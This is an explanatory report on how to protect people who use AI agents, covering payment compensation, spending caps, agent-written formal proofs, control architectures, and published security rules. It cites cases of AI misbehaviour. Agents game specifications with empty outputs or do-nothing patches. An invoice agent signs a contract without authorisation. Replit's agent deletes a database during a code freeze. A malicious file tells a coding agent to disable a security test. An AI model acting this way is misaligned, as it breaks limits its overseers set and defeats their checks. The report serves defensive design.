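Bank transfers have different rules. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers and very small businesses that scammers trick into sending a transfer within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, so the receiving firm also has a reason to close scammers' accounts. The sending firm can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, and it may deduct up to £100 per claim unless the customer is vulnerable. An owner whose agent transferred £95 to a fake airline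 might therefore get nothing back.

Regulators wrote these rules for people deceived by scammers, and it is unclear how a bank would treat a claim if only the agent had been deceived. The duties of the agent's developer are also unsettled. The UK's financial regulator has warned that companies building agents may need its authorisation (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*).

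### Collateral and insurance

Hua and colleagues propose a standard under which users of agents would know in advance what compensation they could claim. If a customer risks only the agent's fee, a third party can hold the fee in escrow until someone confirms that the agent has done the job. Escrow isn't enough when the agent needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result, but an underwriter, acting as an insurer, can promise to repay the customer in return for a premium. The underwriter may also require the agent's provider to put up collateral, which the provider forfeits if the agent fails.

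In one example, a user asks an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The agent's $2 fee goes into escrow, and the underwriter charges the user a 20-cent premium and requires $1 of collateral from the provider. If the user declines the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, the exchange goes ahead only if the user explicitly accepts the whole risk.

A fair premium equals the underwriter's expected loss. For a payment of M with collateral D and an estimated failure probability p, that is p(M − D). With a £100 payment, £10 of collateral and a 1% risk, the fair premium is £0.90. The underwriter adds a margin for costs and reserves. If the true risk is 3%, the expected loss is £2.70, and the underwriter will probably lose money.

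Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 such transactions, with an average failure rate of 15%, and did not try to match real markets. When the underwriter knew the true risks and charged no margin, insurance reduced users' losses by 61%, but the underwriter ended with a deficit of $1,412. Doubling the premium kept the underwriter solvent, but the share of insured transactions fell from 45% to 13%, and insurance reduced users' losses by only 24%.

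When the underwriter failed to recognise any risk, it charged nothing for insurance. Users took the insurance for 82% of transactions, and the underwriter lost $67,483. A guarantee's popularity is therefore poor evidence that the company behind it can pay.

### Capping the loss

Even without insurance, the owner's limit caps her loss on a ticket. If the limit is £100 and 1% of payments go wrong, the expected loss is at most 0.01 × £100, or £1 per payment.

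The cap is more dependable than the failure rate. A scammer who finds a page that always fools the agent can raise the rate from 1% to 100%, but still can't take more than £100 in one payment. The scammer may be able to take many payments, though. If the agent makes 200 a year, the owner could lose up to £20,000, so she also needs a limit on the total. AP2 lets her set a budget for a mandate that the agent may use repeatedly.

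Even when the expected loss per payment is small, whoever insures many users can face a large risk. Suppose 10,000 people each let an agent make one £100 payment, and 1% of payments fail independently. The expected total loss is £10,000, and an insurer with £13,000 in reserve could pay every claim more than 99% of the time. But if all the agents use the same model, one scam may fool them all at once.

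Suppose instead that an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding against everyone, and otherwise no payment fails. Each person's expected loss is still £1, but the insurer now has a 1% chance of facing £1 million in claims, of which its £13,000 would cover 1.3%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring agents, describes a related risk of correlated failures caused by interactions among large numbers of agents. Hua and colleagues' simulation can't show the effect of either risk, because it draws each failure independently.

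A wallet provider could limit this risk by capping the total its customers' agents may pay a new seller in one day. With a £5,000 cap, a fake airline could take at most £5,000 before the provider had time to review it, though a scammer could set up several airlines.

AP2 was first designed for cards, but its developers plan to support instant bank transfers and digital currencies. When a payment is irreversible, no one can take the money back from the seller. An underwriter could still compensate the owner, but only from its own funds or the provider's collateral. The owner should set a lower limit for irreversible payments or have the wallet provider hold the money for a day before sending it.

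A payment limit also doesn't cap losses that aren't money. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to put a price on harm to privacy. To book the flight, the agent may have to give the airline the owner's passport number, which a fake airline could keep even if her bank recovered the £95. The agent should therefore send her passport details only to a list of airlines she has checked herself, and ordinary code should enforce the list.

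## Writing software that comes with a proof

The owner's list of trusted airlines protects her passport number only if the code that enforces the list works. Her spending limits and the sandbox around her developer's coding agent also depend on ordinary code. Little of that code comes with a proof, because until recently a proof usually took far more work than the program it covered. Coding agents are changing this. An agent can now write a program and a proof that it meets its specification, then submit both to a checker, so the developer can rely on the result without having to trust the agent.

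### Finding a proof and checking it

Finding a proof in Lean or Rocq, a similar language, can take an expert months. A small program can check the proof, because each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the agent has to try again.

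Suppose each attempt costs £2 and has an independent 5% chance of producing a valid proof. The agent will need 20 attempts on average, which cost £40. A worse agent that succeeds only 1% of the time will need 100 attempts on average, which cost £200. The agent's error rate affects the cost of getting a proof, but not the correctness of what the checker accepts. If every attempt fails, perhaps because the program has a bug, the developer will know that they don't have a proof.

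The checker has to be far more reliable than the agent. Suppose a language model judged the proofs instead, and accepted every valid one but also 1% of the invalid ones. The first proof it accepted from the better agent would be invalid about 16% of the time. For the worse agent, the figure would be about half, because it fails more often and each failed attempt is another chance for the model to accept an invalid proof.

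The checker is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and researchers have begun to prove checkers correct too. *Keel* (2026) describes one that runs inside an operating system's kernel and checks the proofs that come with small programs before the kernel runs them. Its developers gave it about 64 million deliberately altered proofs, and it never crashed, hung or leaked memory. They point out that such testing checks what the checker's own proof assumes, such as that the compiler works correctly, though it can't add to the proof itself.

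That is worth testing. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes similar tests on a proved version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. As in the three systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined, the bug was just outside what the proof covered.

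### A sorted list with nothing in it

Suppose the website's developer asks an agent for a function that sorts the workshop's orders by delivery date. He specifies that no order in the output may come before one with an earlier date. The agent writes a function that always returns an empty list. An empty list contains no orders in the wrong place, so the proof takes one line. The checker correctly accepts it, but the driver has no deliveries the next morning.

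The developer forgot to require that the output contain the same orders as the input. If he adds only that every order in one list must appear in the other, the function may still drop duplicates. A customer who placed two identical orders for a chair would then get one. The specification has to count them. For an input list a and an output list b, it needs both of these conditions:

- b[i] ≤ b[j] whenever i < j
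- every item x appears exactly as many times in b as in a

Even this doesn't limit how long the function may take or say how to arrange deliveries on the same day.

An error in the assumptions can be harder to notice. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case where researchers asked a model to translate into Lean the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The model's translation made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Any conclusion follows logically from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

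Such errors are common. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of programming tasks with formal specifications, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. CLEVER's creators had accepted all of them. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics into Lean compiled 89.5% of the time but had the right meaning only 60.5% of the time. In another study they cite, language models used as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but their examples come from other researchers.

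A proof can also be about the wrong program. When researchers asked Claude to model how the Etcd database keeps its copies consistent, it wrote essentially the textbook version of the method. Its answer passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend using a rule-based program to translate code into models, because correcting one rule corrects every case that rule affects.

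The developer can't hand the whole job to the agent, but his part is much smaller than reviewing all the code. He has to read the specification and check that the agent hasn't added any assumptions. He can also test whether the specification would accept plainly wrong results. If he had tried an empty list as the output for three orders, he would have found his mistake in a minute.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

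Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest project of this kind so far. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification company, and Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Many programs use such libraries for common jobs like reading image files.

Nobody wrote a new specification for each library. The libraries already had fuzz harnesses, small test programs that feed random data to a library in the hope of making it crash. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned 239 of these tests into theorems:

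1. A compiler combines the library and its test into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor with a relatively simple instruction set. It adds checks that make the program crash if it misuses memory.
2. Theorem's software generates the statement to prove, which is roughly that the program finishes without crashing for every input smaller than 64 MB.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.
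4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the software generates a new statement for the patched program.

The theorem covers every input up to the limit, whereas an ordinary fuzzing campaign might try billions. Claude found hundreds of bugs along the way, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing would be unlikely to reach. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

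Allowing Claude to change the code created a new way to cheat. A library that does nothing never crashes, so it would satisfy the theorem, just as an empty list satisfied the developer's first specification. The project therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for audit.

Nobody needs to read the proofs, which total about 180 million lines according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). People do have to trust the tests, the exact theorem statements, the mathematical models of the processor and Linux, the Rocq checker, and the computer it runs on. The models cover only single-threaded programs on RISC-V, while most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors. In October 2026 the security firm Zellic published what it believes is the first such proof for a complete x86 program under Linux.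 According to *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), x86 is notably harder to model.

### What a harness doesn't try

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz harness makes a poor specification because it usually calls the library in only one way. They built a small example library that lets a program open a block of data, read from it in pieces and close it. The harness opens the data, makes one read of up to 64 bytes and closes it. This sequence never crashes, whatever the data contain, so the theorem is true and an agent can prove it.

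But the library has a bug. It compares the size of each request with the total size of the data instead of the amount remaining. If the data are 64 bytes long and a program reads 40 bytes twice, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end and may return whatever is stored next in memory. Reading in pieces is a normal way to use such a library, but the theorem doesn't cover it because the harness reads only once.

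One proposed kind of harness treats its input as a list of instructions, so that one input might mean "open, read 40, read 40, close". The harness allows every legal sequence of calls and rejects illegal ones, such as reading before opening. A proof for that harness would cover every program that uses the library correctly. These proofs are harder because they must account for arbitrarily long sequences and all the state the library keeps between calls, so Lim and colleagues have published harnesses of this kind for 29 libraries as a challenge to others.

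Their objection is right, but it is mainly about what people may conclude from the project. The proofs rule out crashes in 239 precisely described programs, which is more than testing had done. But someone may see "verified" next to a library's name and assume that the library is safe however a program uses it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but also complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

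In a November 2026 project, *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues used AI agents to prove security properties of the code that encrypts messages in Signal, a private messaging app. One property, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. The proofs connect such properties to the machine code of the unmodified program, which the proofs about the Wi-Fi handshake did not do. About 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. An agent drafted the specifications under human guidance.

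### When a proof is worth its cost

Lim and colleagues note that the seL4 kernel took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. It has about 8,700 lines of code, so each person-year of verification covered roughly 435 lines. If an expert costs £100,000 a year, verification costs about £230 a line.

Anthropic's project isn't directly comparable, because the seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, while most of the new proofs show only that a test never fails. Some of the tests check more than crashes, such as whether compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original, and the proofs cover those checks too. But few people would have paid experts to prove even the simpler property for 123 libraries.

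The code that stops the workshop's assistant from sending one customer's order details to another might be 400 lines long. If there is a 2% chance that a bug in it will cause a leak, and a leak would cost £50,000, a proof that ruled out such bugs would be worth up to £1,000. At seL4's rate, the proof would cost about £92,000, so it would be sensible for the owner to rely on testing. But if an agent can write the proof for £300 of computing time and the developer spends £200 worth of time checking the specification, the proof is worth having.

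Attackers' costs are falling too. Anthropic's stated reason for the project is that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs. If AI raises the chance of a leak from 2% to 20%, the same proof is worth up to £10,000.

Cheaper proofs also make it easier to change proved code. Even a small edit can invalidate a proof, and a business that adds a feature every week can't pay an expert to repair it each time. An agent can write a new proof overnight, and nobody has to review the specification again if it hasn't changed.

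The developer's time doesn't become cheaper in the same way, so proofs are most worthwhile where the specification is much shorter and simpler than the code. Good candidates are the small programs that stand between an agent and the world, such as the part of a privacy system that adds noise, the interpreter that tracks where an assistant's data came from, and the wallet provider's check that a mandate hasn't been used. The rule "no mandate pays twice" takes one line, but the code has to enforce it even when two requests arrive at once or a server fails halfway through a payment. The workshop's home page is a poor candidate because no specification would capture whether it looks inviting.

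### One model writes and another checks

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, propose a similar division of labour for an agent's own actions. They call any AI system that answers requests an AIOracle. A "creative" AIOracle turns the user's request into code for the agent to run. A "boring" AIOracle, which can only accept or reject that code, must verify that running it would satisfy a written constitution before the agent can run it.

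If a user asks for a summary of unread emails, for example, the creative model might write code that fetches the emails, passes them to a second model to summarise and shows the result. The checker could prove that this code doesn't send or delete anything. It couldn't prove that the summary will be accurate, because that depends on what the second model writes.

The creative model has to write code with enough structure and explanation for the checker to verify it. So does the coding agent in the previous example. A safe program can still fail the check because nobody can find a proof, so the agent must choose an approach that it can also prove safe.

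Villa and colleagues prove that if the checker is secure for judging whether a result is harmless (condition φ₁), and the creative model is secure for producing helpful results (condition φ₂), then the combination is secure for both conditions together. Here "secure" means that an attacker can make the system fail only slightly more often than it would without an attack. The theorem lets engineers work on harmlessness and helpfulness separately, but it doesn't show that a secure checker exists for any useful definition of harm. Villa and colleagues say that nobody can define correctness or usefulness for general requests as something a program could compute.

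Earlier researchers proved, under certain assumptions, that no efficient filter can catch every harmful output, because a malicious model can hide a message that the filter can't detect. Villa and colleagues reply that this proof changes both the model and the definition of harm so that the two share a secret code. They say this conflicts with their own requirement that a system work properly when nobody is attacking it. Their reply is fair for a cooperative model, but less so for one that someone has tampered with.

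Asking for a proof gives a more direct answer, provided the checker rejects everything it can't verify. The checker then rejects any code that hides a forbidden action, and obscure but harmless code only wastes time. The protection covers only what the constitution forbids, so a hidden message to another program could still get through if no rule prohibits it.

Villa and colleagues also expect that a checker for general requests might have to be about as complex as the model it checks, and so far more complex than the small program that checks a Lean proof. If the checker were itself a language model, it would be a probabilistic safeguard. Their proposal therefore offers a formal guarantee mainly for rules that ordinary software can check, such as "this code sends no email".

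### Proofs about the physical world

Some researchers hope to extend proofs from programs to their effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, makes the best-known case for this. It proposes that an AI system should come with a mathematical model of the world it acts in, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. If certainty isn't possible, the proof could put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

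Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), aimed to put this into practice. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that check such guarantees.

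In May 2026, Ammann set out revised aims for ARIA's programme in *Safeguarded AI*. AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building open-source tools that let many agents write proofs at once. ARIA also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and turned to making society more resilient. The programme's applications start with cybersecurity, where the systems are mostly software and people can state many requirements exactly. Later applications may include energy grids and medical devices.

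Critics of the wider ambition object that nobody has an adequate formal model of people, biology or society. An engineer can describe every instruction of a processor, but no equations predict how a patient's body will respond to a new drug or what a crowd will do after reading a false report. "Harm" is just as hard to define. A proof based on a poor model might be worse than none, because an agent searching for effective actions could find one whose bad effects the model leaves out, and the proof would certify that action as safe.

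The revised programme accepts part of this. For models of epidemics or the economy, where evidence is mixed and causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests that it may be necessary to verify consistency instead of correctness. Such a proof could show that the parts of an epidemic model agree with one another, but not that the model predicts the next outbreak.

Supporters reply that many useful systems operate in narrow settings that engineers already model well. Suppose the workshop's timber-drying kiln must never exceed 90 °C, and an agent adjusts the heat to save energy. A simple program reads the thermometer every ten seconds and cuts the power if the reading is 80 °C or more. The thermometer is accurate to within 1 °C, the heater can warm the kiln by at most 2 °C in ten seconds, and leftover heat can add 3 °C after the power goes off. The worst case is a reading just below 80 °C when the true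 temperature is almost 81 °C. The kiln can then reach almost 83 °C by the next reading and almost 86 °C after the cut-off.

The agent doesn't appear in this proof, so the proof holds whatever temperature the agent requests. Ammann describes a more general version, in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller are together proved to meet a specification. The main controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, as long as the monitor switches to the backup in time.

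The proof can also guarantee a limit on the probability of harm rather than certain safety. If tests show that the kiln's power switch sticks at most once in 10,000 uses, the proof can guarantee at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of overheating each time the program tries to cut the power. One of Ammann's examples limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, which suits a system such as an energy grid, where there is some risk of blackouts even without an agent.

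Such a limit still depends on the model. The total chance of harm is at most

Pr[harm occurs and the model is right] + Pr[the model is wrong].

If the first number is one in a billion but there is a 1% chance that someone has fitted a stronger heater, the owner can claim only that the risk is below about 1%. She could lower that figure by inspecting the heater, but not by proving more. Engineers can inspect a kiln and measure how its parts behave, but nobody knows how to reliably estimate the chance that a model of society is wrong.

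The reply works for kilns and probably for much of an energy grid, but it doesn't show that proofs could bound the effects of an agent free to act anywhere. Evidence from narrow settings is encouraging. Ammann notes that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But those proofs were about software and didn't require a model of the pilot.

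An agent also has to stay within the setting the proof describes. The kiln's guarantee holds if the agent can only request a temperature. If it can also send email, it might persuade an electrician to bypass the cut-off because the kiln keeps shutting down. The proof would then need a model of how the electrician responds to a persuasive message, and no such model exists. The owner should therefore limit the kiln's agent to requesting a temperature and not give it an email account.

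## Deciding which kind of protection a task needs

The workshop owner can get a proof about her kiln because the kiln's agent can do only one thing. Most tasks, though, combine actions that code can check exactly with actions that someone has to judge.

| Task | What code can check exactly | What people can only judge or estimate | After a failure | Protection that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing statistics | Total privacy loss | Whether the agent's explanation is true | Nobody can recall a published figure | Proof |
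| Warning about scams | Whether the bank placed a call | Whether a message is a scam | The user still decides for herself | Probabilistic safeguard |
| Answering mail | Who may receive a customer's details | Whether a reply is accurate | Dana can query a wrong date, but a leak is permanent | Outer limit, with judgement inside it |
| Sharing documents | Which folder a file comes from | Whether a page is confidential | A supplier may agree to delete a file | Outer limit, with a classifier as a second check |
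| Running commands | Which files and addresses the agent can reach | Whether a command suits the request | A backup restores files but not secrets | Outer limit, with recovery |
| Paying | Amount, payee and number of payments | Whether the seller is honest | A bank or insurer may repay the loss | Outer limit, with fraud scoring and compensation |
| Writing proved software | Whether the proof is valid | Whether the specification is the right one | Depends on what the software controls | Proof, with a person checking the specification |

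The last column gives only the main protection. Most tasks need more than one, so it is better to choose a protection for each action than for a whole task.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests finding the actions that matter most by identifying an agent's "maximum completed effect", which it defines as the most serious outcome the agent can cause before something independent of it has to make another decision. In one example, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies, each of which a person approves. The approval limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read the sensitive records by then and might disclose them by another route.

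### Seven questions about an action

The differences between the tasks come down to these questions:

1. Can someone state the property exactly, and can code enforce it at one point?
2. Can an adaptive attacker keep trying?
3. Can anyone undo the harm or repay it?
4. Do small failures add up?
5. Does a miss leave the person worse off than having no safeguard?
6. Can testing show that failures are rare enough?
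7. What does a false alarm cost?

An exact property can still be the wrong one. OpenAI describes an invoice-processing agent that notices the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the agent can keep working. The seller and the amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract. Before relying on a rule, its writer should look for a harmful action that the rule would allow.

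A measured failure rate is a much better guide when attackers can't easily make repeated attempts to find a weakness. A scammer can test a thousand wordings on his own phone for free, but someone who impersonates patients at a pharmacy counter risks arrest every time, so few people can keep trying until they find one that works.

Cancelling an action doesn't always undo it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, gives the example of an agent that sends a user's address to a restaurant to make a booking. If the booking fails and the agent tries another restaurant, the first one still has the address.

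Whether a low failure rate is acceptable depends on how many actions the agent takes and how much harm each failure does. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions a day and 1 in 10,000 goes wrong, or about 1.8 a year. The owner can ignore these failures if each costs £20, but if each sends a customer's address to a stranger, about 18 customers will have lost their privacy after ten years.

By the same numbers, she needs a failure rate below about 1 in 180,000 to expect no more than one leak in ten years. Under the 3/n rule, she would need about 550,000 trials without a failure to show this. An update to the model or one of its tools could then make the results out of date, which is why Jenkins and colleagues consider a single certification insufficient for agents.

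Whether a miss makes someone worse off depends on what would have happened without the safeguard. A scam detector usually supplements the user's own caution. But if a company replaces the clerk who checked payments with the detector, the detector has to do better than the clerk did.

False alarms matter most where refusing to act is itself dangerous. A needless scam warning wastes a minute, but an agent that wrongly withholds a medicine may put a patient in hospital. A designer can't make such an agent safe by having it refuse whenever it is uncertain.

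### Four outcomes

The designer can use the answers by considering one action at a time and assuming that the model gets it wrong as badly and as often as its access allows.

1. If people can undo or absorb the total harm, use a probabilistic safeguard with recovery. It should leave people better off than no safeguard would, and its false alarms should cost less than the harm it prevents.
2. If they can't, but someone can state the property exactly and code can check every relevant action, enforce the property and prove it.
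3. If only a narrower rule is exact, enforce that rule as an outer limit and leave the rest to judgement. The limit must make the remaining harm bearable, or keep the agent to conditions in which measurements show that it does better than the alternative.
4. If none of these is possible, don't delegate the action. The agent can still prepare it for a person to decide.

Measurements can justify the third outcome only if no attacker can adapt to the system.

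Where a proof isn't worth the effort, the designer can rely on tested code. *Scaling Trust* (2026), the plan for another ARIA programme, applies similar reasoning to interactions between agents. Secure hardware is practical now but gives weaker guarantees than newer forms of cryptography, so ARIA suggests it for low-stakes interactions. For higher stakes, it suggests the cryptography, provided the job is small or its users can tolerate slow computation.

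None of the seven tasks falls entirely under the fourth outcome, but most include an action that does. For instance, a coding agent shouldn't publish its own unreviewed changes to a live site. A designer can often move an action to a better outcome by changing what the agent can access, as with the staging copy of the workshop's website.

### Driverless cars and the demand for proof

A simpler rule, that high-stakes tasks need proof, would exclude driverless cars. They can kill people, and nobody can prove that they won't, because a proof would need an exact definition of safe driving and a model of how every pedestrian, cyclist and driver behaves.

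Waymo's measured safety record is nevertheless impressive. The company says that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). If Waymo's 82% figure is right, and people had driven the same miles while its cars were kept off the road until someone produced a proof, there would have been 100 injury crashes for every 18 that Waymo's cars had.

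Deaths are too rare to provide the same kind of evidence. About one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so by the 3/n rule a fleet would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. Waymo's 270 million miles would fall just short even if there had been no deaths.

Showing an improvement takes much longer. Let H be the number of people human drivers would kill over some distance, and suppose a fleet is 20% safer. It will kill 0.8H people on average, and chance will typically move the count up or down by about √(0.8H). For 95% confidence, the gap between the two averages has to be about 1.64 times that spread:

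0.2H ≥ 1.64 × √(0.8H), which gives H ≥ 54.

Human drivers kill 54 people in about 5.4 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used a slightly higher death rate and arrived at 5 billion. No developer of self-driving cars had then driven more than about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before they went on sale.

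*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this calculation assumes a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of deaths. The objection matters most for very safe fleets. For a fleet that halves the death rate, the formula above gives about 540 million miles, but an exact calculation gives roughly 1.2 billion. Safety can be judged much sooner from injuries than from deaths. At the national average of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have injured about 200 people over Waymo's distance but killed only two or three.

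An average can also hide a situation that the software handles badly. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says that there were no injuries or collisions, but it stopped driverless freeway rides in every city.

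Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction, and Waymo's corrections had not solved the problem. Every car runs much the same software, so a mistake one car makes at a closure is likely to recur at the next closure. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven earlier.

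California limited where Waymo's cars may drive until the company shows that they can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. It didn't demand a proof, but it didn't accept the cars' good average as enough either. The cars still give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. This third outcome seems right because the regulator kept the cars out of the conditions in which they were failing and preserved their benefit elsewhere.

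The same argument doesn't justify releasing hospital records through a filter that makes fewer mistakes than a clerk. People who want medical secrets can study the filter to find ways around it, whereas construction closures aren't designed to fool the car. Privacy failures are also harder to count than crashes, because a patient may never learn that a neighbour has worked out her diagnosis. And the hospital has a safe alternative, which is to publish less.

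The rule about high stakes also fails for some tasks whose stakes look low. Releasing any one noisy count from the hospital seems to carry little risk, but the releases still need a proof because the privacy loss adds up.

### Four published sets of rules

Companies and governments have published their own rules for choosing controls. They agree that developers should not rely on the model alone, but their rules would lead to quite different controls for the workshop's assistant, which reads Dana's email and can access the orders file.

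*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) combines fixed rules with models that look for attacks. A program outside the model checks each action before it happens. It might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user about purchases between $100 and $500. Once the agent has read something from a suspicious source, the program might also require the user's approval for emails to outsiders. So the workshop's assistant could usually answer Dana by itself. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a Google refund agent design that follows the same approach.

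Díaz and colleagues explain that fixed rules lack context. For example, sending an email after reading a document may be what the user asked for, or it may be theft. They add that models can take context into account, but new attacks can fool them, so they aren't enough on their own for critical or irreversible actions. The purchase rule would also let an agent make 20 purchases of $99 without asking anyone, unless another rule limits the total.

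Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

If an agent needs all three, a person or another reliable check must approve what it does. The workshop's assistant has all three, so its owner could let it read mail only from people she trusts, take away its access to the orders file, or approve its emails to customers.

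The rule is easy to apply, and it removes the combination an attacker needs to steal data. But it treats each property as either present or absent, so an agent that can only send one customer a delivery date counts the same as one that can email anybody. Meta also says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, and that a design can satisfy it and still fail if the user approves actions without checking them.

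The Five Eyes security agencies (from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) are much stricter. Their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Read literally, this would keep the assistant away from the orders file. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs doing at all. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the guidance on 1 May.

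The agencies justify this caution by the limits of current testing. Small differences in wording can change test results, and the results only partly reflect real conditions, so the agencies consider it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Until testing methods improve, they would prioritize "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

They also suggest requiring several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes. This recommendation is harder to defend, because the agents may all make the same mistake if they run on the same model.

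*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers. It recommends fixed controls on what an agent can reach and do, supplemented by classifiers, and warns against relying on detection alone. But it lets each business choose how strict the limits are, saying that the business should weigh security against usefulness and may give skilled users more freedom. On this view, the workshop's owner could keep the assistant and decide how much to restrict it.

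Some of the disagreement arises because Google, Meta and the Forum's members build agents and want people to use them, while the agencies advise operators of critical infrastructure and don't suffer the consequences of work left undone. For a small workshop, Google's mixture is the most practical, if the owner adds limits on totals and on who may receive each customer's details. Meta's rule is a good first check, because it quickly identifies the agents that need more thought. The agencies' rule makes most sense where a failure could cut off a town's water.

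### Turning dangers into rules

These documents give less guidance on finding the dangers of a particular task. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that engineers use for aircraft. The method is designed to find harm that arises when parts of a system interact, even if each part works properly. The Five Eyes agencies recommend it too.

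Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user's new appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease conflicts with a meeting with Bob. The agent moves the meeting and emails Bob the reason, disclosing the user's private health information even though nobody attacked the agent and each tool worked correctly.

The analysis starts with everyone the agent affects, including people such as Bob who never use it. For each person, the designer writes down what they value and turns it into a possible loss. The user values privacy and could lose it, while Bob values prompt notice and could miss a change. The designer then works out which actions would cause each loss, decides which losses matter enough to prevent, and writes rules that code can check. In this case, there are two:

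- an email may not contain details that are private to people other than its recipient
- after each change to an event, the agent must email everyone attending it

Doshi and colleagues sort such rules into four lists. Code blocks some actions, requires others, allows some without asking the user, and has the user confirm the rest. The list of required actions is especially useful because most rules for agents only prohibit actions, and people can also suffer when an agent fails to act.

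They tested the idea on a formal model of the calendar agent, using a program that tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found a leak when the rules were absent but found none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell those attending. In this simplified model, every piece of information already had a correct label. A real calendar would need something to label the appointment as private, and that might be a classifier that can make mistakes.

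The analysis also covers only the losses people think of. It is still better than waiting for incidents, and it forces the designer to consider people who have no say in how the agent works.

### Design principles

The published rules and the seven tasks together support several principles for designing an agent.

The decisive check should be outside the model. Replit's agent deleted a database during a code freeze because the freeze was only an instruction. OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that reads a malicious file containing instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The agent may obey, but the harm stops there if other software blocks the package and only a person can merge the change.

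Removing access that an agent doesn't need should come before adding checks. The hospital's agent, for example, can't leak a record it has never seen. If the agent does need access, someone has to check every way it could cause harm, as Claude Code's unguarded ping command showed.

Narrowing a task can make it possible to write an exact rule for it. Nobody could define "confidential" for the workshop's files, but a rule could simply name the folder called For Suppliers. Doshi and colleagues prefer agents with one job, because it is hard to say exactly what a general-purpose agent must never do. With narrower tasks, however, the owner needs several agents or has to do some of the work herself.

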